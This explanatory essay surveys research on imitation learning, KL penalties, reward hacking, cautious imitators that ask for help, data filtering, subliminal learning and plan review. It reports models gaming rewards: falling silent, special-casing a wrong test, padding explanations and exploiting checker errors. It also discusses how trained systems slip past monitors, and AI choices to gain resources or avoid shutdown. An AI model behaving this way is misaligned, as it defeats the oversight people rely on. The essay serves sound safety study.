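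The usual method, a penalty on each token, proved hard to tune. Either the agent found a trick whose reward outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the agent learned nothing. So the researchers built the agent so that its total divergence over a conversation could not exceed a budget, which they set at 10 nats in four runs and 20 nats in three. They discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent earned much less reward than the others.

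With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and silence on both sides left room for many more replies. Five replies worth 0.9 each in a warm conversation would earn the agent 4.5, while twenty empty ones would earn 10. The agent also stopped leaving blank lines between turns, which made room for even more replies. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the agent to drop the blank lines or guarantee empty replies, but it used almost all of that budget to move towards silence, with moderate success.

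Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. Once a transcript contains several empty turns, Mixtral assigns high probability to more of them, so staying silent adds almost no further divergence. The switch to score-seeking in the theorem follows the same pattern, with most of the divergence at the start. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversations and kept the divergence budgets unchanged, the average divergence per token halved, but silence was about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

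Cohen and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, to compare the agents' teaching with that of the unmodified Mixtral. The 10-nat agent won 15.3 per cent of these comparisons and the 20-nat agent won 11.3 per cent. When the two agents were compared with each other, the 20-nat agent, which had the looser budget, won 17.7 per cent of the time.

An agent that always does something the imitator does with probability p is ln(1/p) nats from the imitator. A limit of 10 nats therefore lets the agent always stay silent only if the imitator stays silent in at least one in e^10, or about 22,000, conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that a real teacher would keep saying nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" in even one conversation in 22,000. They conclude that the agent is probably more than 10 nats from the people who wrote the training text, although it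 is at most 10 from Mixtral.

That inference is reasonable, but it is exact only for an agent that falls silent in practically every conversation. If half of the 10-nat agent's conversations were silent, its budget would allow a behaviour that occurs once in 2 billion. For the 20-nat agent, which did fall silent, the threshold is one in 485 million, and it is much harder to be sure that real silence is rarer than that. No one counted silent teachers in the training text, either. The web also contains worksheets and script templates with blanks after the speakers' names, so Mixtral may have been imitating such documents accurately.

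The experiment supports the claim that training can settle on a simple behaviour to which the imitator gives little probability. It doesn't test whether near-optimal plans are simple in general, as the theorem's argument requires. Silence probably earned close to the maximum here, but its simplicity is unrelated to its high reward. Silence also takes no skill and isn't ruthless, since a silent teacher deceives and coerces nobody. An embezzlement plan has to get many details right, so the small probability a real imitator gives to embezzlement may fall mostly on plans that would fail. In the abstract of their 2025 published version, Cohen and colleagues still describe present systems as too weak to show the predicted failure precisely.

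### Tests from 2026

Other researchers have since found that training can settle on simple behaviour of this kind. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models trained with imperfect rewards converged on templates that ignored the input, or refused harmless requests. In one chart-reading task, where the reward depended only on the answer's format, training multiplied the reward by 4.7 but accuracy by only 1.1.

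In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) examined how training changes the rate of wrong answers that a checker accepts. They used a model small enough to calculate every probability exactly. It was given 64 multiplication problems with 100 possible answers each, and for each problem the checker accepted the right answer and one planted wrong answer. In the original model, 12.8 per cent of accepted answers were wrong, and the optimum with a KL penalty would leave that share unchanged.

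With actual training, the share of wrong answers fell to 2.5 per cent when each planted answer was acceptable on only one problem. When the same wrong answer was acceptable on all 64, the share averaged 16.0 per cent, although the ten runs ranged from 2 to 56 per cent. With a learning rate three times as high, the share ended well above its starting point in all ten runs. When each problem had its own copy of the model, the share did not depend on how many problems the answer was acceptable on.

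This happens because the model uses the same weights for every problem. Rewarding a wrong answer on one problem makes it more likely on all of them, and penalizing it makes it less likely. In the same way, a ruthless habit that is rewarded on most tasks could grow from a very small initial probability, while one that is rewarded on a single task could shrink. An imitator's error in one unfamiliar situation is therefore only a partial guide to what a trained system will do there.

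Evidence on KL penalties is mixed. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) penalised divergence from a reference persona (the character a model adopts under a particular prompt). Without the penalty, reinforcement learning led the models to exploit flaws in the reward 42 to 55 per cent of the time. With it, they did so at most 0.2 per cent of the time under every prompt tested, and kept their gains in accuracy.

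*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports less success with penalties for behaving differently from a known safe system. When good performance required very different behavior, often no penalty strength prevented cheating without also preventing the improvement.

These results are compatible with the theorem, which concerns what a penalty permits after something unprecedented happens. A penalty may stop a known form of cheating on familiar tasks and still allow a new one. A contributor to the forum discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suspects that penalties mostly keep individual sentences natural. If so, the model might write fluent paragraphs that lead to a plan for cheating.

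### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with the cautious one that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed. The cautious imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to it, and asks for help when the plausible models disagree. A model is plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of all models ranked at or above it.

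When the company drops the countersignature, one model of the clerk predicts an honest payment and the other predicts theft, both with certainty. If α is one in 10,000, both models are plausible. The lowest probability either model gives each action is zero, so the imitator asks the clerk. Her honest answer rules out the model that predicted theft, and the imitator can then make the next payment itself.

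In the travel agency simulation, the plausible models disagreed less sharply. After 1,000 steps, their estimates of the chance of one particular recommendation for the second client ranged from 11 to 44 per cent. When that client needed a recommendation, the imitator would therefore make this one on its own 11 per cent of the time.

The guarantee is short to prove. As long as the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. So for any system,

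KL(system‖cautious imitator) ≥ KL(system‖person)

A system within 10 nats of the cautious imitator must also be within 10 nats of the person. If the person would never take an action, the cautious imitator gives it zero probability, and a system within any finite number of nats of the imitator can't take it. These guarantees hold as long as the true model stays in the plausible set. The chance that it ever drops out is at most α divided by its initial weight. If that weight is one in 1,000 and α is one in 100,000, the guarantees hold with a probability of at least 99 per cent.

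A small α makes the imitator ask more often. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum, but their upper bound on that sum is enormous. In the travel agency simulation, with about half a million possible models, the bound is roughly 10^50 if all the models start equally likely. The imitator actually asked about 490 times. The theorem therefore shows that requests eventually become rare, but it is almost no use for predicting when.

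A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the forum post that announced the imitator, described a case in which the imitator can't avoid making many requests. Suppose there are N models of the person, only one of them true, and N decisions. At one decision, all the bad models predict the same catastrophic action and only the true model predicts something else. At each of the others, a single bad model is wrong and the rest are right. Every decision pits one model against all the others, so the imitator can't tell which decision is dangerous and has to ask the person about all N. If N is astronomically large, nobody could answer that many questions.

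One of the imitator's designers replied that this arrangement is far-fetched. Most wrong models make many early mistakes, so ordinary data would eliminate them quickly. The number of requests would then depend on the weight left on models that predict well until they have a chance to cause harm, relative to the weight on the true model.

Another commenter sketched a method for yes-or-no choices that acts without asking only when one answer's lead in weight is larger than the total weight the harmful models could have. The method asks far less often if harmful models have little weight compared with the true one. The commenters disagreed about whether this is so, and one thought the harmful models might have 2^100 times the true model's weight or more. They also said that many systems might stop to ask at the same moment, which could be dangerous if people had come to depend on them.

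All the guarantees assume that the true model of the person is among those the imitator considers, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede is unrealistic in many settings. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) tries to relax that assumption for an imitator that stops acting when conditions change. It compares a base policy with alternative policies, which may disagree with it on familiar data, but with a penalty. The imitator then stops slightly too often in familiar conditions, in exchange for a lower risk of stopping too late in new ones.

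Nobody has yet built the cautious imitator at the scale of a modern language model. A natural approximation is to train several models and take the lowest of their probabilities, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible. The models might all fail to capture the same explanation of the data, and then they would agree and the imitator would not ask for help.

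The remedy also limits what a system can achieve. Cohen and colleagues expect it to allow "decently-superhuman performance" but not the best possible. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of their paper objected that the approach works only until somebody wants an AI to do something people can't. A second reader doubted that imitation is fundamentally more limited than reward, because both require extrapolating from past cases. The first reader replied that people can judge some results without recognising the steps that led to them. People would approve of a cure for malaria even if it involved steps that no person would have taken, and it is not obvious what a cautious imitator would ask its demonstrator about such steps.

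## Filtering the demonstrations and filtering the plans

The other main reply is that ruthless plans may not be rare enough, so developers should filter them out. A developer can remove ruthless examples from the demonstrations before training the imitator, or check the imitator's plans before anyone uses them. Either filter will miss some ruthless items and reject some ordinary ones.

### What a filter does to the odds

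Write m for the miss rate and f for the share of ordinary plans that the filter wrongly rejects. A ruthless plan gets past the filter with probability m and an ordinary one with probability 1 − f. The odds rule therefore applies, with getting past the filter in place of success:

odds after filtering = odds before × m/(1 − f)

Suppose selection has raised the ruthless share to 50 per cent, as it did on the hard contract. A filter that misses 1 per cent of ruthless plans (m = 0.01) and rejects 5 per cent of ordinary ones (f = 0.05) multiplies the odds by 0.01/0.95. This reduces the share to about 1 per cent, which is still ten times the imitator's original rate of one in 1,000. For the filter to cancel selection completely, m/(1 − f) must be no more than one divided by the success ratio. If the filter still rejects 5 per cent of ordinary plans, it can miss up to 19 per cent of ruthless plans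 and cancel a success ratio of 5, but it can miss only about one in 1,000 to cancel a ratio of 1,000.

If the filter's mistakes are unrelated to success, the firm gets the same result whether it filters before or after selection, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. On the hard contract, filtering first cuts the ruthless share from one in 1,000 to about one in 95,000, and selection then raises it to the same 1 per cent.

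With graded scores, it makes some difference whether the firm filters before or after choosing the top plan. Suppose the firm draws 693 plans and every ruthless plan outranks every ordinary one, so that the top plan is ruthless half the time. If the firm filters only the top plan, it gets no plan 52 per cent of the time, and 1 per cent of the plans that pass are ruthless. If it filters the whole batch first and then takes the best remaining plan, it almost always gets one, and 0.7 per cent of the plans it gets are ruthless.

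When a developer refits on winners for several rounds, filtering the demonstrations once only delays the rise of ruthless plans. With a constant success ratio of 5, their share reaches 76 per cent after five rounds without a filter. With the filter, it is 3 per cent after five rounds but 80 per cent after eight. Filtering the winners in every round would keep ruthless plans rare if the filter's misses were random. But a fixed filter tends to classify the same kind of plan the same way, so it will miss the ruthless plans that passed the first round again in later rounds. Their share will then rise much as if the developer had filtered only once.

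### When the filter misses the plans that work

A developer would normally measure the filter's miss rate on a random sample of ruthless plans. The miss rate among ruthless plans that succeed can be far higher, and that is the rate that matters after selection. If the filter misses half of the successful ruthless plans, it lowers the ruthless share on the hard contract only from 50 to just under 35 per cent.

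A filter can catch most ruthless plans in a random sample and still miss many of the successful ones. Out of a million plans for the hard contract, 1,000 are ruthless, and 100 of those succeed. Suppose the filter misses 50 of the 1,000, or 5 per cent. If its misses are random, about five of them are successful plans, and 5 per cent of the plans that pass both the filter and the selection for success are ruthless. If all 50 are successful plans, the filter has missed half of the successful ruthless plans.

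The miss rate among successful ruthless plans can be as high as the overall miss rate divided by the success rate of ruthless plans. If only 1 per cent of ruthless plans succeed, a miss rate of 1 per cent doesn't guarantee that the filter catches any of the successful ones, because they could be exactly the plans it misses. The order of the two checks still doesn't matter in a pass/fail test, since the same plans pass both in either order. But the formula will give the wrong answer if the miss rate put into it comes from a random sample.

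There are good reasons to expect this correlation. A forged reference that names a real client and gives a plausible contract value is more likely than a clumsy one to get past both the filter and the panel that judges the tender. The overlap is greatest when the filter and the panel use the same evidence, for example when both have read only the bid. The opposite correlation is also possible. A detailed blackmail plan may be more likely to work than a vague one, but it is also easier for a filter to recognise.

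*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) formalizes the problem for models rewarded for passing an automatic check. The reward can keep rising while a growing share of the rewarded answers merely exploit the checker's mistakes. A monitor with the complete training record, including every prompt, answer, verdict and gradient, could still be unable to tell which accepted answers are correct. The checker's verdicts are the record's only evidence of correctness, and they are the same for a good answer and a successful cheat.

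A useful filter therefore needs evidence that was not used to measure success. In the tender, phoning the client named in a reference exposes skilful forgeries as well as clumsy ones. The firm can limit the number of calls by phoning only about plans it is about to use.

### Labelling the demonstrations

Filtering demonstrations requires identifying the ruthless ones, and modern training sets contain hundreds of millions of documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered on this scale to stop language models from learning facts that could help someone make biological weapons. They used one model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A word search then cleared the documents that contained few or none of these terms, which made up about 92 per cent of the main training set. The strong version of the filter removed all the others. For the final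 stage of training, a weaker version passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, trained on labelled examples, and kept those it classified as harmless. The strong filter removed 9.4 per cent of the documents from that stage and the weaker one 5 per cent. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training the models.

This filtering works because dangerous biology has a distinctive vocabulary. Deceit is harder to filter because it has no such vocabulary, and labellers seldom have the facts that would expose it, such as the private ledgers behind an annual report. The language model that judged conversations for Abdulhai and colleagues did have the true facts.

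Labellers who know the facts can still disagree. Abdulhai and colleagues review a long philosophical dispute over whether deception has to be intentional and whether it includes staying silent and leaving someone with a false belief. Counting false statements to measure deception misses a seller who misleads a buyer with selected truths. Another measure in their comparison adds up every change in the listener's beliefs, so it also gives a high score to a seller who corrects the buyer's mistakes. The definition of ruthlessness used here avoids some of these problems, but it requires labellers to guess what the other party would reject, which is hard in doubtful cases like the invented rival offer.

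Many documents also mix material worth keeping with material worth removing. If a negotiation contains forty honest messages and one serious lie, a filter that works on whole documents must either discard the honest messages or keep the lie. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested removing individual tokens instead. The aim was to prevent models from learning medicine while leaving their knowledge of biology intact, and token filtering did this with less harm to biology than document filtering. With token filtering, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth.

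A token filter could remove the lie from the negotiation but not deceit by omission, because an omission has no words to remove.

Rathi and Radford also found that poor labels made filtering less effective. A developer can compensate by setting the filter to remove more, but this removes more harmless text too. Rathi and Radford cite another concern, that models which learn efficiently may need only a few mislabelled examples to learn what the filter was meant to remove. If so, removing 99 per cent of the ruthless demonstrations may not make the imitator's ruthless plans a hundred times rarer.

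### Whether a model can rebuild what the filter removed

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions about the biology that had been filtered out. When the filtered models had to assess each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. The researchers then tried to teach the models this biology by training them on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after the original training.

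However, the filtered models answered well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. Similarly, a filter may remove accounts of a bribery scheme from an imitator's training data, but the imitator may still find one by searching the web, or a user may paste one into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that a second safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal activity on the harmful subject, protected against such questions. Combining the two methods gave the best protection overall, but no model withstood further training followed by questions with the answer supplied.

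Models can also learn from fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. Many ruthless plans would be easier to reconstruct than a language, because their parts are common and harmless. An imitator that can write a genuine reference and knows how panels check references needs only to insert false facts to forge one. Removing every forged reference from the demonstrations would therefore leave the imitator largely able to forge them, though it might do so less often.

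O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to go along with harmful requests. Earlier studies they cite filtered out toxic and harmful text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour, even after safety training. One proposed explanation is that a model has to understand bad conduct to avoid it. Rathi and Radford saw no such problem with medical knowledge. Their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did.

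If the distinction is right, filtering can weaken premise 4 for schemes that depend on rare knowledge, such as how a particular bank's auditors choose which accounts to inspect. It would do much less about everyday deceit, which is a propensity that needs no special knowledge.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report the closest test of filtering for a propensity. They also trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, but removed text about AI systems, which accounted for about 9 per cent of the documents. They then told the models they were AI assistants, described 4,174 situations and offered two actions in each. The bad action typically helped the AI gain resources, avoid being switched off or preserve its own goals. They trained another model on unfiltered text plus invented documents in which AI systems behaved well, which made up about 1 per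 cent of its training text.

| Training text | Bad choices, questions drawn from articles | Bad choices, questions drawn from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, with good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The invented documents covered the situations in the article questions but not those in the textbook questions, so the improvement carried over to new cases. On the article questions, filtering multiplied the odds of a bad choice by 0.55. If such choices were plans under selection, a success ratio of only 1.8 would undo this. Adding good examples multiplied the odds by 0.12, and undoing that would take a ratio of about 8.

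The difference between the models persisted after Tice and colleagues gave them all the same further training in helpfulness and safety. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9 per cent of the time and the unfiltered model 34 per cent. A model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI also did better than the unfiltered one after this further training. The researchers suggest that learning about bad behaviour early may make it easier to train away, which is another reason not to rely on filtering.

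The study provides little direct evidence about ruthless people, because its filter left accounts of human fraud and betrayal in place. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than composing a plan that works. Still, the results suggest that a developer should look for demonstrators who could have gained by cheating but didn't. Such examples would lower the base rate and cover some of the circumstances that ordinary records leave out, such as a clerk making payments that nobody checks.

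### Filtered examples from an unfiltered source

When a developer refits the imitator on its own successful plans, those plans become the new demonstrations. Filtering out the ruthless ones may not be enough, because the rest can still carry traces of how the imitator produced them.

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, programming problems and the tests its programs had to pass. The researchers made one test in each set wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating that test as a special case. A prompt encouraged the model to do this if necessary, and 28 per cent of its programs cheated this way.

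The researchers drew ten programs for each problem and kept only honest ones. Another model judged which were honest, and one researcher then checked many of the selected examples by hand and removed two or three cheats that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples. They trained GPT-4o-mini on these without the prompt that had encouraged cheating. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated significantly more often than before training. When they kept the prompt in the training examples, cheating fell.

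The most likely explanation is the reasoning that the model wrote before each program. This reasoning mentioned the tests in half of the honest examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32 per cent, and identified one as wrong in 20 per cent. Training apparently made the model reason about the tests more, which sometimes led to cheating. The same 146 examples also increased cheating in GPT-4o. They reduced it in two models that already cheated often, though by less than training with the original prompt did. One commenter predicted that most of the effect would disappear if the researchers trained on the programs without the reasoning, which they had not tried.

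The researchers say the effect is almost certainly not why leading models cheat, and they found it only in this one task and a multiple-choice version of it. Special-casing a test is also much less serious than fraud. But a firm could easily do something similar if it prompted an imitator to win contracts at any cost, discarded the ruthless plans, and then retrained the imitator on the rest with a neutral prompt. If the honest plans included reasoning about whether to bribe an official, retraining could make bribery more common. The firm would need to filter the reasoning as well as the plans, or keep the original prompt in the training examples.

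Subliminal learning is a stranger effect, because even a careful reader would find nothing to remove. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported it in 2025, and *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes the design. Cloud's team gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls or a tendency to misbehave, and had it produce unrelated material, such as lists of numbers. A filter then removed anything that referred to the trait. A "student" model trained on what was left acquired the trait, while a control student trained on an ordinary model's output did not.

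Van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced the effect with animal preferences and number lists, and extended it to politicians. One Qwen student named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 78 per cent of answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for the control. But another model, Ministral, showed almost no effect, and some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal. A simple classifier could barely distinguish a teacher's numbers from ordinary ones.

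The effect extends beyond numbers to ordinary sentences. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that a teacher can transmit a preference merely by paraphrasing such sentences, even when their content is strictly filtered. Only two of the five animal preferences tested transferred strongly.

The effect of many rounds matters for refitting. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) passed a love of owls down a chain of ten students. Each student began as a fresh copy of the same base model and trained only on numbers its predecessor generated. When asked to choose an animal, the teachers mentioned owls in every answer, the first students in 55.6 per cent of answers and the tenth in 21.1 per cent. The untrained model never mentioned them. These figures come from three chains, two of which used teachers chosen because most of their output passed the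 filter. The experiment did not reward the trait, so it shows how slowly a trait can fade when it brings no advantage. Without the usual system prompt, the tenth students never mentioned owls, but measurements of their internal activity still showed a shift in the teachers' direction. A behavioural test under a single prompt could therefore miss the trait.

One possible remedy is to filter examples by influence instead of content. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, estimated how much each training example had pushed a student model towards its preference, and removed those with the largest effect. In a Qwen student that had learned to like dogs, this reduced the preference to below the original model's level. It worked less well for a preference for elephants, and in another model, OLMo, removing whole examples did almost nothing.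 Removing individual tokens was more reliable, but the best way to find them required extra teachers with different preferences, which a developer who didn't know what trait to look for could not easily supply.

Subliminal learning seems to matter little when an imitator is first trained. According to Vo and colleagues, transmission in the original experiments required the teacher and student to share a base model or behave alike, and human demonstrators are not copies of the imitator. Refitting on winners meets that condition, but most of the evidence concerns favourite animals, and the kind of training matters. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added numbers. According to Vo and colleagues' summary, the effect disappeared when the researchers trained the whole model.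 A second group also found the effect reliably only with such methods, but regards them as part of the explanation and does not consider the effect an artefact.

### Rejecting a plan for its means

A developer can check the imitator's plans instead of changing the imitator. A reviewer, either a person or another model, reads how each plan reaches its goal and rejects any plan whose method is ruthless, however well it scores. A plan can depend on secrecy and still be ordinary, as with the poker bluff. A sealed bid, for example, loses its value if rivals read it, but the rivals accept that bids are secret.

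When filtering plans, a reviewer can check each one directly against the definition of a ruthless plan, using evidence that the success measure ignores. This depends on the plan stating its means. For example, "Obtain three references from earlier clients" could describe honest letters or forged ones. A strict reviewer can reject any plan that doesn't say who will write the letters, which catches more forgeries but also rejects more honest plans that are just brief.

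An incomplete check of the method can fail like an incomplete check of the result. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a model that learned to explain decisions by naming the features behind them. When an exact checker graded the explanations, training raised the average score on new cases from 0.73 to 0.87. When a weaker checker tested only whether the named features were enough to settle the decision, the model learned to pad its explanations. Late in training, one explanation named eight features when only three mattered. Rewarding only the outcome gave the model no learning signal in 137 of 150 training steps, so an exact check of the method can also help a system learn.

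Padding is harmless, but a plan could satisfy a similar checklist by accurately describing every permitted step and leaving out the bribe. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design (2026)* points out that a model trained to satisfy a monitor still maximises an imperfect reward, so training may favour whatever the monitor misses. Developers can also avoid selecting on the part of the output most likely to deceive, as Cicero's designers did.

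Filtering reduces success most where ruthless plans had the greatest advantage, which is also where the firm most needs to filter. On the easier contract, almost all winning plans are ordinary, so a filter that misses 1 per cent of ruthless plans and rejects 5 per cent of ordinary ones reduces the chance that a draw yields a usable winner from 10.0 to 9.5 per cent. The firm can make up for this with about 6 per cent more draws. On the hard contract, where half of the winners are ruthless, it needs about twice as many draws as it would without the filter. Under graded scoring, filtering can cause a further loss, because the best honest plan may bring in less money than the best dishonest one.

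The firm also needs more draws if the filter's wrongful rejections are concentrated among successful plans. An honest bid may look suspicious because its price is so low. If the filter rejects half of the ordinary winners on the hard contract, the firm needs about four times as many draws as it did without a filter, and the ruthless share of what remains is 2 per cent instead of 1.

### Approving every step

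A person can also approve each step before the system carries it out. This helps most with plans that change along the way, because a reviewer who approved the original plan may not have seen the later steps. It also works well against schemes with several openly ruthless steps. If the reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each ruthless step, independently of the others, a scheme that needs three such steps gets through about once in 1,000 attempts.

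A scheme made of ordinary-looking steps is much harder to stop, because the reviewer will readily approve each one. To recognise the scheme, the reviewer has to keep a record of earlier steps and consider what they would accomplish together, which takes far more work than approving the latest step.

Even simple approval takes a lot of time. At three minutes a step, a reviewer needs five hours for a task with a hundred steps, and one who wrongly rejects 5 per cent of honest steps will send the system back about five times. Waiting for approval may also make the system miss a deadline or lose a client. A firm could save time by requiring approval only for payments, new contacts and statements that outsiders will rely on, but the system could then carry out a scheme through steps that nobody reviews. The cautious imitator described earlier asks for help less often, but it asks what the demonstrator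 would do, and a ruthless demonstrator might choose the ruthless step.

Reviewers who approve steps can be fooled too. If a reviewer sees only what the tender panel will see, a convincing forgery will probably fool both. The reviewer needs access to the underlying facts and enough independence to refuse a step even if it would win the contract.

### Returning no plan

If no plan drawn so far passes both the filter and the success test, the system can stop without returning a plan or keep drawing. Continuing to draw is dangerous when honest plans cannot succeed. Suppose an official awards a contract only to bidders who bribe him. Every winning plan is then ruthless, so any plan that passes both checks must be one the filter missed. With a very good filter, the system will take longer to find such a plan, but the plan will still be ruthless.

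Limiting the number of draws controls this risk. Suppose half of a firm's tenders are like the hard contract, and the other half are impossible to win honestly, though ruthless plans win them 10 per cent of the time. The filter misses 1 per cent of ruthless plans and rejects 5 per cent of ordinary ones, and its mistakes are independent of whether a plan would succeed. The firm stops drawing when it reaches the limit or a plan passes both checks.

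| Maximum draws per tender | Hard tenders with a plan | Impossible tenders with a plan | Ruthless share of all plans returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 10,000 | 62% | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 9.5% | 9.6% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 51% |

With a limit of 10,000 draws, the firm gives up 38 per cent of the hard tenders and keeps the ruthless share below 3 per cent. Raising the limit to 100,000 recovers almost all of the hard tenders, but makes nearly a tenth of the plans ruthless. Without a limit, the same filter lets through a ruthless plan for every impossible tender.

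Declining does little harm when the firm can bid for something else. It does much more when a patient needs treatment or a company is about to run out of money, and users will also press hardest for another attempt in these cases. An empty result is still useful, because it may mean that the task has no honest solution, and a person can then change the goal or complain about the official. To preserve the option of declining, the developer must not score an empty result as a failure when refitting the imitator, because selection would then favour versions that always return something.
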